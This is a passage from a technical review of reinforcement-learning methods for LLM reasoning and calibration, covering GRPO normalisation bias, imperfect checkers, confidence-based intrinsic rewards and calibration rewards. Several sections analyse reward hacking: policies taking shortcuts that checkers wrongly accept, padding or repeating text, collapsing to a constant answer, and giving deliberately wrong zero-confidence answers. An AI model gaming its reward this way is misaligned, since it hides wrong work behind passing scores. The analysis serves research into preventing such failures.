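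If average confidence in the Qwen3-8B run exceeded 0.98 while 57.5% of answers were wrong, confidence in the wrong answers must have averaged at least 0.965, because confidence in the right ones couldn't exceed 1. That would be direct evidence of high confidence in errors, but it depends on the doubtful 0.98 figure. The average also doesn't separate problems the model sometimes solves from those it never does. A better test would compare confidence before and after training only on problems with no correct rollouts.

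### Dividing by the group standard deviation

Some overconfidence comes from a specific step in GRPO. Bereket and Leskovec studied tasks where the outcome is random and the model answers with a probability p̂. Its reward is ln p̂ if the event happens and ln(1 − p̂) if it doesn't. This is the logarithmic score, so the best policy reports the event's true probability p.

Write r(p̂, 1) and r(p̂, 0) for the two rewards, and μ₁ and μ₀ for their averages over the policy's predictions. The true advantage of predicting p̂ is

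A = p[r(p̂, 1) − μ₁] + (1 − p)[r(p̂, 0) − μ₀]

All the rollouts in a group face the same outcome, so GRPO divides by one standard deviation, σ₁, when the event happens and another, σ₀, when it doesn't. On average, its estimate is approximately

Â ≈ (p/σ₁)[r(p̂, 1) − μ₁] + ((1 − p)/σ₀)[r(p̂, 0) − μ₀]

Apart from a constant factor, this is the true advantage for an event with different odds. The original odds, p/(1 − p), have become

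p/(1 − p) × σ₀/σ₁

If the predictions cluster around p̂, then σ₀/σ₁ is about p̂/(1 − p̂), because ln(1 − p̂) changes faster than ln p̂ by that factor. If an event has a true probability of 0.8 and the policy already predicts about 0.8, the true odds are 4 and σ₀/σ₁ is about 4, so GRPO trains toward odds of about 4 × 4 = 16, or a probability of 0.94. Once the predictions reach 0.94, σ₀/σ₁ is about 16 and the target rises to odds of about 4 × 16 = 64, or a probability of 0.985. Each rise in confidence moves the target higher, until the predictions reach the edge of the permitted range.

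Without the division, the average estimate is the true advantage multiplied by (G − 1)/G, where G is the group size. This changes the size of the step but not its direction.

Bereket and Leskovec first tested this on 10,000 synthetic questions in 20 categories, each with its own true probability. The model was a table that output a probability between 0.01 and 0.99 for each category. After training with standard GRPO, it predicted 0.99 for every category with a true probability above one half and 0.01 for every category below one half. Its ECE was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without the division. AUROC, which here measures how well the predictions separate events that happened from those that didn't, was 0.75 with the division and 0.82 without it. Accuracy was 0.75 in both cases.

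The second experiment used Qwen3-4B and real data from a CRISPR screen, in which biologists alter genes and measure the effects on cells. The model predicted the probability that altering a gene would have a strong effect on a particular pattern of gene expression. On alterations that weren't in the training data, standard GRPO had an ECE of 0.292, compared with 0.036 for GRPO without the division by the group standard deviation. Accuracy was again almost the same, at 0.67 and 0.68. PPO, which doesn't use this division either, had an ECE of 0.038.

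With more than two outcomes, the distortion does not always make predictions overconfident. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that for large groups, GRPO trains toward probabilities proportional to q(k)/σₖ, where q(k) is the true probability of outcome k and σₖ is the standard deviation of the rewards when k occurs. The full formula also includes a small constant to prevent division by zero. If the true probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the standard deviations are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, the target is 0.56, 0.33 and 0.11, which is sharper than the true distribution. If the standard deviations are instead 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the target is 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27, which is flatter and makes the second outcome the most likely.

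Ye and colleagues found overconfidence in practice. They trained GLM-4.5-Air to search news articles and forecast events, using either the Brier score or the logarithmic score as the reward. Whichever score served as the reward, both became worse during training with the division than without it. Accuracy remained similar, but the forecasts became too sharp.

This bias can't account for all the overconfidence in RLVR. When a question has a fixed answer and the reward depends only on whether the model gets it right, every rollout shares the same standard deviation. Dividing by it changes the question's weight, but not which of its rollouts the update favours. Wang and colleagues also saw AUROC decline after they removed both the division and the penalty for drifting from the reference model.

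### RLVR compared with supervised fine-tuning

*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) compares RLVR with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model directly on the correct answers. The experiments used three Qwen3 models and 500 training examples for each of two tasks: answering multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge and deciding whether a prompt was safe. The confidence signal was the probability of the decision token, the single token that gives the model's choice. The table shows the results on CommonsenseQA, the multiple-choice dataset used for training.

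| Model | Base accuracy | Base ECE | SFT accuracy | SFT ECE | RLVR accuracy | RLVR ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 67.5% | 0.299 | 68.6% | 0.074 | 73.7% | 0.244 |
| Qwen3-4B | 77.0% | 0.210 | 79.1% | 0.088 | 81.8% | 0.170 |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.5% | 0.168 | 81.3% | 0.060 | 83.8% | 0.148 |

RLVR gave the highest accuracy, but SFT had a much lower ECE. SFT was also better calibrated on two datasets that neither method had trained on. The base models in this experiment were already overconfident, so RLVR didn't create the overconfidence. If confidence exceeded accuracy in every bin, RLVR raised average confidence only from 97–98% to 98–99%, and ECE fell from the base models' level because accuracy rose by more than that.

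The RLVR models also reasoned before choosing, while the SFT models gave the decision token immediately. A decision token that follows a chain of reasoning usually can't reflect the model's whole uncertainty about the question, as the token of an immediate answer can. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the difference in calibration comes from the reward.

Yaldiz and colleagues examined the decision token by sampling 64 responses per question from the base models. The token had a probability above 0.99 in 94.6% to 99.9% of responses, depending on the model and task. They then replaced the reasoning before the decision with reasoning from another example that supported a different choice. The decision followed the new reasoning in 92% to 100% of cases, usually with a probability still close to 1. As in Li and colleagues' tests with conflicting evidence, the token mostly repeated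 the conclusion of the reasoning.

They argue that RLVR can't improve calibration because the model produces almost no rollouts with moderate confidence for it to reinforce. But a right-or-wrong reward wouldn't favour such rollouts even if they were common. Suppose a certain kind of reasoning in a yes-or-no task leads to the right conclusion 70% of the time. A model that always gives the conclusion its reasoning reaches earns 0.7 on average. A model whose decision token has a calibrated probability of 0.7 gives the opposite answer in 30% of samples, so it earns 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. The reward therefore pushes a calibrated decision token toward certainty.

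*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) likewise concludes that rewarding correctness doesn't produce calibration, which needs its own training. The shortage of moderate confidence does become an obstacle when a reward scores confidence directly. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning on a model's own rollouts can learn only from the confidence values that appear in them.

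### Checkers that accept wrong answers

So far the checker has always been right. To see how much damage an imperfect one can do, consider a policy with two options: honest work, which the checker accepts 60% of the time, and a wrong shortcut, which it always accepts. The policy initially takes the shortcut with probability s₀ = 0.02. Training maximises the acceptance rate minus a KL penalty of strength β for moving away from the initial policy:

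s + 0.6(1 − s) − β[s ln(s/s₀) + (1 − s) ln((1 − s)/(1 − s₀))]

Here s is the new probability of the shortcut. Setting the derivative to zero gives

s/(1 − s) = s₀/(1 − s₀) × exp(0.4/β)

The 0.4 is the difference between the two acceptance rates. The table assumes that honest work is correct exactly when the checker accepts it.

| Policy | Probability of shortcut | Answers accepted | Answers correct |
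|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.02 | 61% | 59% |
| β = 0.1 | 0.53 | 81% | 28% |
| β = 0.05 | 0.98 | 99% | 1% |

Halving the penalty squares the exponential factor, raising it from about 55 to about 2,980. With no penalty, the optimal policy always takes the shortcut. Ma et al. and Yaldiz et al. both trained without a KL penalty, but they computed rewards by comparing answers with known solutions, which leaves less room for this kind of shortcut.

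After training with β = 0.05, nearly every rollout takes the shortcut. If the shortcut always leads to the same wrong answer, agreement is about 0.98 and answer entropy is close to zero. Training has raised the likelihood of that answer because the checker accepts it, so high likelihood is now a sign that the checker accepts an answer, no longer that the answer is correct. At β = 0.1, the shortcut is already more likely than the alternative, and a majority vote over many rollouts would usually choose its answer.

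A checker can make many mistakes without leading training to favour wrong answers. If it rejects 40% of correct answers at random and accepts 10% of wrong ones, correct answers still earn an average reward of 0.6 and wrong ones 0.1, so training favours the correct ones. But training can reinforce a wrong response if the checker accepts it more often than honest attempts and the policy produces it often enough.

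Learned checkers are especially vulnerable to reward hacking, which is why DeepSeek avoided them for reasoning tasks. When no program can check a result, such as a long explanation, evaluators often use another language model as a judge. Tu and colleagues warn that these judges can be manipulated and that changes as small as reordering the options can shift scores by as much as the improvements that papers report.

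## What happens when confidence itself is the reward

Training on an intrinsic reward follows the same steps as RLVR, except that a confidence signal replaces the checker. Developers can therefore train on questions that nobody has solved, but nothing in the process penalises an answer for being wrong.

### What the methods reward

Developers have turned most of the common confidence signals into rewards. The table follows the classification by He and colleagues.

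| Method | What earns a rollout a high reward |
|---|---|
| EM-RL, RENT | Low token entropy, averaged over the response |
| EM-RL, second version | High average log-probability of the tokens |
| Intuitor | High self-certainty |
| RLSC | High probability of the whole response |
| RLSF | A wide probability gap at the tokens of the final answer |
| TTRL | A final answer that matches the group's most common one |

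TTRL (test-time reinforcement learning) gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, while the other rewards are graded. Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced RENT in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*. They prefer entropy to voting because it also works for long free-form answers, where votes are hard to count. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) introduced Intuitor in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*. They chose self-certainty partly because earlier work had found it less biased towards long responses.

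All of these methods take the assumption that confident answers tend to be right from semi-supervised learning, which trains a classifier on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Entropy minimisation, from 2004, trains the classifier to make confident predictions on the unlabelled examples, much as RENT does for tokens. Pseudo-labelling, from 2013, uses the classifier's own confident prediction as the label, much as TTRL uses the most common answer. The labelled examples keep correcting the classifier throughout training, but methods that rely on intrinsic rewards have no labelled examples to correct the model.

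Questions that every rollout gets wrong have no effect in RLVR, but they can have a large effect on training when the reward is confidence. Graded confidence scores nearly always differ slightly between rollouts, and GRPO divides by their standard deviation, so a tiny difference gets as much weight as a large one. If half of the rollouts score 20.00 and half score 20.01, their advantages are −1 and +1, the same as for scores of 10 and 20. When the policy never solves a question, the update therefore reinforces its most confident wrong answers.

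Voting can penalise correct answers. Suppose five of eight rollouts give the wrong answer 40, two give the right answer 41, and one gives 7. Each rollout that answered 40 gets an advantage of +0.77, while each correct one gets −1.29.

### The majority-vote update

He and colleagues derive what voting does to the policy when training maximises the expected reward minus a KL penalty of strength β. With the reward held fixed, the best policy is

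π*(y | x) ∝ π(y | x) × exp(r(y) / β)

Here π is the policy before the update. Responses that end in the majority answer have a reward of 1, so their probability grows by a factor of e^(1/β) before rescaling. All other responses have a reward of 0 and a factor of 1. If the majority answer has a total probability of p, its new probability p* satisfies

p* / (1 − p*) = p / (1 − p) × e^(1/β)

Voting thus multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β), whether that answer is right or wrong. Suppose β is 1, the most common answer is wrong and has a probability of 0.40, and the correct answer has a probability of 0.35. Each round in the table starts from the policy that the previous round produced.

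| Round | Wrong majority answer | Correct answer | All other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

After three rounds, a lead of five percentage points has become near-certainty. He and colleagues generalise this pattern in their Theorem 1. The probability of the initial majority answer converges to 1, and its distance from 1 shrinks geometrically at a rate of e^(−1/β). *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, a 2025 paper on self-rewarding training, contains an earlier proposition to the same effect.

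The theorem depends on resetting the reference policy at every step. Standard training measures the KL penalty from a fixed reference, usually the policy before training. In the example, the best policy would then give the wrong answer a probability of 0.64 however long the training ran. But a fixed reference offers little protection when the penalty is weak. At β = 0.005, the odds grow by a factor of e²⁰⁰, or about 10⁸⁷, so the best policy is practically certain of its answer even without resets. That may be why a penalty of this strength delayed collapse by only about 40 steps in He and colleagues' experiments, although they attribute the short delay to a conflict between the reward and the penalty. Their default runs had no KL penalty.

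The main text of the paper also assumes too little about progress. It requires only that the majority answer's probability rise at every step, but the sequence 0.40, 0.50, 0.55, 0.575 and so on can rise forever without passing 0.60. The proof in the appendix makes the stronger assumption that each update covers at least a fixed fraction of the distance to the optimum. This is enough to establish the limit of 1. (One inequality in the proof points the wrong way, but the result survives: the distance to 1 never grows, so each step still shrinks it by at least a fixed factor.)

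The stated rate is exact only near the limit and only if every update reaches its optimum. In the table, the distance to 1 is multiplied by 0.59, then 0.47, then 0.41, approaching e⁻¹, or about 0.37. If each update covered only a tenth of the distance to its optimum, the factor near the limit would be 0.94.

Finally, the theorem assumes that the same answer wins every vote. With eight rollouts in the example, the correct answer would get more votes than the wrong one in about 36% of the first groups, despite its lower probability. Luck in the early votes can therefore decide which answer takes over. When He and colleagues tested the assumption on four problems, they used 1,024 rollouts for each, and with that many, a less likely answer rarely wins. The leading answer never changed, and its share rose from between 7% and 15% to at least 98.5% within 50 steps.

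Rewards based on likelihood sharpen the distribution over whole responses instead of the distribution over answers, which can favour a wrong answer. If the reward is the average log-probability, the same derivation shows that training raises the probability of a T-token response to the power 1 + 1/(βT) and then rescales. For responses of 200 tokens and β = 0.005, the power is 2. Suppose three chains of reasoning lead to the correct answer with probability 0.2 each, and one chain leads to a wrong answer with probability 0.4. The correct answer's total probability falls from 0.6 to 0.43 after one round of squaring and rescaling, and to 0.16 after a second. A majority vote would have favoured the correct answer, but the likelihood reward favours the wrong one because its chain is the most probable.

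He and colleagues argue that other intrinsic rewards sharpen the policy too. Their general argument is a proof sketch that does not cover self-certainty, because a response can have high self-certainty without being among the most probable.

### Training on one problem at a time

To observe sharpening without interference from other problems, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 random problems from MATH500. Each run lasted 100 epochs, with eight rollouts per update and the average log-probability as the reward.

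In 22 of the 25 runs, the policy grew more certain, but its greedy answer was correct at the end only if it had been correct at the start. The researchers tracked only correctness, so one wrong answer may have replaced another. Of the other three runs, two went from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. In the two that improved, the highest-scoring rollout was usually correct even while the greedy answer was wrong. In the one that got worse, the highest-scoring rollout alternated between right and wrong.

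Training on one problem also changed answers to others. For six problems, the highest-scoring rollout was mostly wrong, so training on any of them reinforced an error. Yet after each of these runs, the policy solved two test problems that it had previously got wrong. These two problems had also improved in the earlier runs, so the policy could probably already produce correct solutions to them. Reinforcing an error on one problem can therefore help on another, but two favourable examples are too few to show how often this happens.

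### Rise and collapse on a large dataset

The main experiment compared voting and true labels as sources of reward. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 maths problems. Each training step used 64 problems, with eight rollouts per problem. They tested the model on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, sampling 32 solutions per problem.

At first, training with the voting reward matched or beat training with true labels on all three tests. As training continued, the voting reward kept rising, but it agreed less and less with the true reward and accuracy fell, so the voting reward alone would not have shown the decline.

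In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues observed a more abrupt version of the same failure, in which accuracy on held-out tests collapsed at almost the same moment as the voting reward jumped. *From the Inside Out*, a 2026 study of confidence calibration, compared voting with true labels as the reward for Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024. Agreement among the model's answers rose considerably faster under voting, without a matching gain in accuracy.

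He and colleagues then varied the sampling temperature, the number of rollouts, the KL penalty and the batch size for each update across five intrinsic rewards. Most settings changed only when collapse occurred. Under voting, runs with 32 rollouts per problem collapsed within 180 steps and runs with 16 within 220, while runs with eight or fewer did not collapse during the full pass through the data. Extra votes estimate the policy's currently preferred answer more precisely, but they don't make that answer more likely to be correct. The smallest batches led to collapse even sooner, within 20 steps, because the policy kept training on rewards from an earlier version of itself.

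Even with the most stable combination of settings, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data. He et al. do not name the reward used in that run. Under voting, the larger Qwen3-4B-Base became unstable sooner than the 1.7-billion-parameter version.

### How each reward fails

The rewards fail in different ways because each formula can be exploited by a different shortcut. RLSC's reward, the probability of the whole response, made responses very short. This probability shrinks with length, so the policy can increase its reward far more by skipping the reasoning than by improving it. For example, a bare ten-token answer with a probability of 0.8 per token gets about 2,500 times the reward of a 1,000-token solution with 0.99 per token.

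He and colleagues suggest that dividing by length would reduce this bias. But the average log-probability is already divided by length, and using it as the reward in their experiment led to repetition instead, as did using average token entropy. Once a model has written a passage, another copy of it is easy to predict. Suppose that a 500-token solution has an average entropy of 0.3 nats. If the model adds 1,000 tokens of repetition at 0.01 nats each, the average falls to 0.11 and the reward improves, although the repetition contributes nothing to the solution.

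Self-certainty declined more slowly. He and colleagues attribute this to its comparison with a uniform distribution, which makes it less aggressive than a reward for probability. Its formula supports that explanation. If two tokens each have a probability of nearly 0.5 and the policy shifts them to 0.99 and 0.01, entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.06 nats. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and the other tokens' probabilities unchanged, self-certainty rises by only about 0.00003 nats. So the reward gives the policy almost no direct incentive to settle on one of two leading tokens.

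Voting also declined slowly, since neither brevity nor repetition raises agreement by itself. A model can exploit it by giving the same answer every time. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) shows two responses from Qwen2.5-3B after 846 steps of training on science questions. In one, the model correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 g of sucrose. In the other, it derived the correct formula for a wheel's maximum speed. In both cases it then gave 0 as its final answer, and every rollout earned the full reward because they all gave that answer.

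Models usually copy the conclusion of their reasoning, but here training taught the model to override it. *Co-rewarding* (2025) found the same kind of collapse in maths training and reports that performance on other tasks, including programming, changed little. The reasoning remained largely intact, and only the final answer became useless. Training on entropy or self-certainty did a different kind of damage by concentrating probability on very few tokens.

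### Limits of the sharpening account

Theorem 1 does not predict that a model will answer 0 to everything. If training only concentrated the model's answers to each question on its initial majority answer, final accuracy would equal the accuracy of the original model's majority vote, not fall close to zero. It is also unlikely that 0 was the original model's most common answer to a question about grams of sucrose.

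The theorem treats each question separately, but a real policy uses the same parameters for all of them. A behavior that produces agreement on one question can therefore spread to others, and giving the same answer to every question produces perfect agreement on all of them. When a policy collapses on a large dataset, it may have learned a new shortcut that spread across questions, as well as amplified its old errors.

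Shared parameters can also raise accuracy above the level that sharpening allows. He et al. applied TTRL to Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, without using the answers. Before training, a majority vote over 1,024 samples was right on 50.8% of the problems. After training, single responses were right 68.1% of the time. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the figures were 37.3% and 48.9%. Training on some problems must have corrected the leading answer on others.

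### Where the early gains come from

Part of the early improvement has little to do with reasoning. Under a chat-style prompt, Qwen2.5-1.5B produced repetitive nonsense and solved only 0.2% of GSM8K. After Intuitor training it solved 71.1%, compared with 74.7% after GRPO with true answers. A model can't learn grade-school arithmetic from its own confidence alone, so most of this gain must come from abilities it already had but could not use in that format.

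*No Free Lunch* (2025) fits this explanation. It found that intrinsic rewards matched or beat RLVR early in the training of base models but did little to improve models that had already learned to follow instructions. He and colleagues summarise the paper as arguing that models first learn the right output format, then deteriorate as training suppresses the high-entropy connecting words that support reasoning. They object that entropy can't be the deciding factor, because in their own comparisons base models started with higher entropy than fine-tuned versions but performed worse and collapsed sooner.

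Prabhudesai and colleagues tested whether RENT teaches only formatting by training a second set of models with a reward for the correct format alone. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH500 | AMC | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.6% | 76.2% | 42.3% | 11.0% | 31.1% |
| Format reward | 91.3% | 77.4% | 45.8% | 15.6% | 33.8% |
| RENT | 91.1% | 82.3% | 50.1% | 27.0% | 36.5% |

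RENT did better than the format reward on four of the five benchmarks, so formatting doesn't explain all of its gains. But on those four, the researchers trained and tested on the same questions, though training didn't use the answers. Only GSM8K had separate training and test questions, and the four Qwen models improved by 0.3 to 1.1 points on it. They had little room to improve, since most already scored above 85%. Mistral-7B, which started at 38.1%, gained 11.1 points with RENT, compared with 1.2 with the format reward.

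Prabhudesai and colleagues also show accuracy and confidence rising together during training and take this as support for using confidence as a reward. Both also rise early in runs that later collapse, so this pattern can't show that the reward is safe to keep optimising. In a separate analysis, they found that confidence correlated most strongly with accuracy in the last few tokens of a response and very little in the early tokens.

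### The dispute over Intuitor

Zhao and colleagues make the strongest case that a confidence reward can remain stable. They trained Qwen2.5 base models on 7,500 MATH problems, using 128 problems per update and seven rollouts per problem. With Intuitor, their confidence-reward method, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 61.2% on MATH500 and 79.2% on GSM8K, compared with 63.6% and 82.6% for GRPO with true answers. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test unlike the training data, Intuitor scored 15.3% and GRPO 8.5%.

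Intuitor also learned faster at first. After ten updates, the same model had reached 61.8% on MATH500 and 81.1% on GSM8K, ahead of GRPO on both. GRPO then kept improving, while Intuitor finished slightly below its early scores.

To test for reward hacking, Zhao and colleagues compared self-certainty scored by the original base model, which stayed fixed, with self-certainty scored by the current policy, which changed during training. Near update 100, the policy learned to exploit the fixed scorer by adding a second, already-solved problem to its answers. Responses became much longer, and validation accuracy collapsed. Training stayed stable when the current policy was the scorer.

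Zhao and colleagues conclude that online self-certainty prevents reward exploitation, but their experiment shows only that it prevented this exploit for the length of the run. The formula does not penalise predictable padding, even when the current policy does the scoring. GRPO does block a more direct shortcut. It treats each rollout's score as a fixed number, so an update reinforces the text that scored well without directly rewarding the policy for making its distributions more peaked. When the researchers instead maximised self-certainty directly as the training objective, the model hacked the reward and its performance collapsed.

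Later runs contradict the general conclusion. In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained three other models with Intuitor on MATH. Accuracy rose early and then fell in all three. Between steps 30 and 80, Qwen3-1.7B's average self-certainty rose from 55.03 to 61.54, while its validation accuracy fell from 73.43% to zero. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's accuracy also fell to zero.

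In one response from late in training, the model computed 284 / 2 = 142 while looking for divisors, then listed and checked the divisors repeatedly but left out 142. Its average self-certainty on this problem had nevertheless risen from 93.74 at the best checkpoint to 101.60 at the last.

Lu and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and in another of their comparisons Intuitor's accuracy fell only from 69.7% to 62.7%. He and colleagues found self-certainty stable across different numbers of rollouts, neither collapsing nor improving much. But their learning rate was one-thirtieth of Zhao and colleagues', so their policy may have changed less. The long runs refute the claim that an online scorer prevents hacking, but they don't show that every Intuitor run collapses. The stable runs also weaken He and colleagues' conclusion that every intrinsic reward eventually fails.

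Much of the disagreement comes from when the methods were measured. Lu and colleagues also compared them at their best checkpoints, where the differences nearly disappear for the two Qwen models. The table gives average accuracy over 12 maths and science benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Intuitor | TTRL | GRPO with true answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.7% | 24.9% | 27.1% | 27.6% |
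| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.0% | 34.5% | 35.6% | 36.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.2% | 43.5% | 43.7% | 43.8% |

But the researchers chose these checkpoints by validation accuracy, which requires knowing the correct answers. A developer without those answers would not know when to stop training, because the reward keeps rising after accuracy starts to fall.

Lu and colleagues propose an alternative, SIF, that is meant to make the reward harder to exploit. It sorts the self-certainty values of a response's tokens from highest to lowest and averages them in ten windows. A response beats another if it has the higher average in at least eight windows, and it earns a reward if it beats at least three quarters of the others. SIF also leaves out short responses and skips groups in which every remaining response has the same reward. In one comparison, accuracy fell 0.7 points from its peak with SIF and 7.0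 points with Intuitor. A few extremely certain tokens are no longer enough for a response to win, but a wrong response that is confident throughout can still earn the reward.

### The self-confirming loop

*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) attributes the instability to reward errors that depend on the policy's confidence. It measures the size of these errors, how closely the reward follows the policy's own preferences, and whether the reward tends to be too high or too low.

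Under voting, a correct majority answer produces no errors in the reward. If the majority answer is wrong, voting rewards every rollout that gives it and none of the correct ones. In the example with β = 1, this means 75% of rollouts get the wrong reward at the start and 97% after three rounds. The errors also shift towards excessive reward. At first, 40% of rollouts get too much reward and 35% too little, but after three rounds the figures are 93% and 4%. Yuan and colleagues measured the same shift in real training runs.

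To find out which kind of reward error does the most harm, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on synthetic arithmetic problems with known answers and added controlled errors to the true rewards. As errors increased, the model learned more slowly and reached lower accuracy, until training collapsed. For the same total amount of error, rewarding wrong answers did more damage than withholding rewards from right ones. Both weaken the push towards correct answers, but rewarding wrong answers also pushes the policy towards them. Tying the reward more closely to the policy's preferences strengthened whichever direction the majority answer favoured.

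A graded vote, which gives each answer a reward equal to its share of the rollouts, helps only a little. Yuan and colleagues prove that it has a smaller average error than an all-or-nothing vote if the correct answer is the second most common. In the earlier example with five votes for 40, two for the correct 41 and one for 7, the average error falls from 0.88 to 0.59. But GRPO's normalisation undoes most of this improvement. The wrong majority answer still has an advantage of +0.76, and the correct answer's advantage rises only from −1.29 to −1.07.

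RLER computes rewards from several different policies and uses disagreements between them to find and penalise confident mistakes. It then merges the policies into a single model. In the reported results, RLER improves on the best competing intrinsic method by 6.2% and falls 3.6% short of RLVR. The method can only correct mistakes that the policies don't share, and even strong models from different developers share more errors than chance would predict.

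*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes other safeguards for voting. One of them, TTRL-Guard, is designed to detect when correct answers are disappearing from the votes and to intervene before a wrong majority becomes entrenched. According to the survey, such methods make the model less likely to confirm errors, but the reward still comes from the model's own distribution of answers.

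## Rewarding a model for stating its confidence accurately

A reward can depend on both a model's stated confidence and whether its answer is right. RLVR uses only correctness, and intrinsic rewards are computed without checking the answer. To combine the two, the model states the probability that its answer is right, a checker marks the answer, and a proper scoring rule penalises the gap between that probability and the outcome. This training needs questions with known answers, so it is most useful if the model's stated confidence stays accurate on questions whose answers are unknown.

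### The RLCR reward

Damani and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). After reasoning, the model gives an answer, analyses how it might be wrong, and writes a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is the usual 1 or 0 for correctness minus the Brier penalty:

Right answer: 1 − (1 − q)²

Wrong answer: −q²

If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

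p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

As with the Brier score alone, the model earns the highest average reward by stating its true chance of being right, p. That average is p², which grows with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. With a 30% chance of being right, it earns 0.09 on average by stating 0.3 and loses 0.27 on average by stating 0.9. Giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0, so it never beats an honest attempt on average.

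The formula also makes rare successes on hard questions count for less than in RLVR, unless the algorithm rescales the rewards within each group, as standard GRPO does. At confidence q, the reward for a right answer is 2q higher than for a wrong one, whereas in RLVR the difference is always 1. If the model accurately reports a confidence of 0.1 on a hard question, the difference is only 0.2.

### Results on questions and mathematics

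Damani and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on 20,000 questions from their modified version of HotpotQA, in which many prompts lack one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer the question. They tested it on HotpotQA and on six datasets it had not trained on, which cover trivia, science, common sense and maths. For comparison, they trained a second model of the same size to classify the RLVR model's answers as right or wrong.

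| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA AUROC | HotpotQA ECE | New datasets accuracy | New datasets AUROC | New datasets ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| RLVR with classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The RLVR model has an ECE equal to its error rate and an AUROC of 0.5, as would a model that wrote "100%" every time. On HotpotQA, RLCR removed nearly all of that miscalibration and lowered accuracy by less than one point.

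The gain in discrimination was smaller. RLCR's Brier score on HotpotQA was 0.21, while a constant confidence of 0.62 would score about 0.24, so most of the improvement over RLVR's 0.37 came from getting the average confidence right. The RLVR model's answer-token probabilities, with an AUROC of 0.72, ranked answers slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence did.

On maths, RLCR again matched RLVR's accuracy (72.7% compared with 72.9%) and lowered ECE from 0.26 to 0.10. The classifier reached the same ECE and ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78 compared with 0.67. RLCR ranked answers as well as the classifier when Damani and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on 500 examples of uncertainty analysis written by DeepSeek-R1. But this fine-tuning lowered accuracy on unrelated datasets to 43.8%, below the base model's 47.8%.

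The reward mattered more than the extra analysis. Prompting the RLVR model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model still had an ECE of 0.09 when prompted to skip the analysis, while using less than half as many tokens.

### A scoring rule that pays for wrong answers

Replacing the Brier penalty with the logarithmic score seems harmless, because that score is also strictly proper. With a weight of 1, a right answer earns 1 + ln q and a wrong one earns ln(1 − q). Honest reporting then earns, on average,

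p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

This is negative whenever p is below about 0.65. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence near 0 earns almost exactly 0, so the model does better by giving one on any question that it has less than about a 65% chance of getting right. For a given answer, the scoring rule makes stating its confidence honestly the model's best choice, but the model also chooses the answer, and it can easily predict that a deliberately wrong one will be marked wrong.

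The table gives the expected reward for an honest attempt under three rules. Giving up earns about 0 under all of them.

| Chance of being right | RLCR | Brier penalty doubled | Log score, weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.04 | −0.12 | −0.30 |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | −0.08 | −0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.30 |

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking and derive the condition that rules it out. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer with confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. The scheme is safe if and only if some function h satisfies

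f′(c)/(c − 1) = g′(c)/c = h(c), with h(c) ≤ 0 and f(0) ≥ g(0)

where f(0) and g(0) are the limits as confidence falls to zero. The equality and the sign of h make honest reporting optimal. They also ensure that higher confidence never lowers the reward for a right answer or raises it for a wrong one. The inequality at zero protects accuracy. For an honest model, the expected reward changes at the rate f(p) − g(p) as p rises. Since f never falls and g never rises, f(0) ≥ g(0) guarantees that becoming more accurate never costs the model anything. If h is always negative, honesty is the only optimal report.

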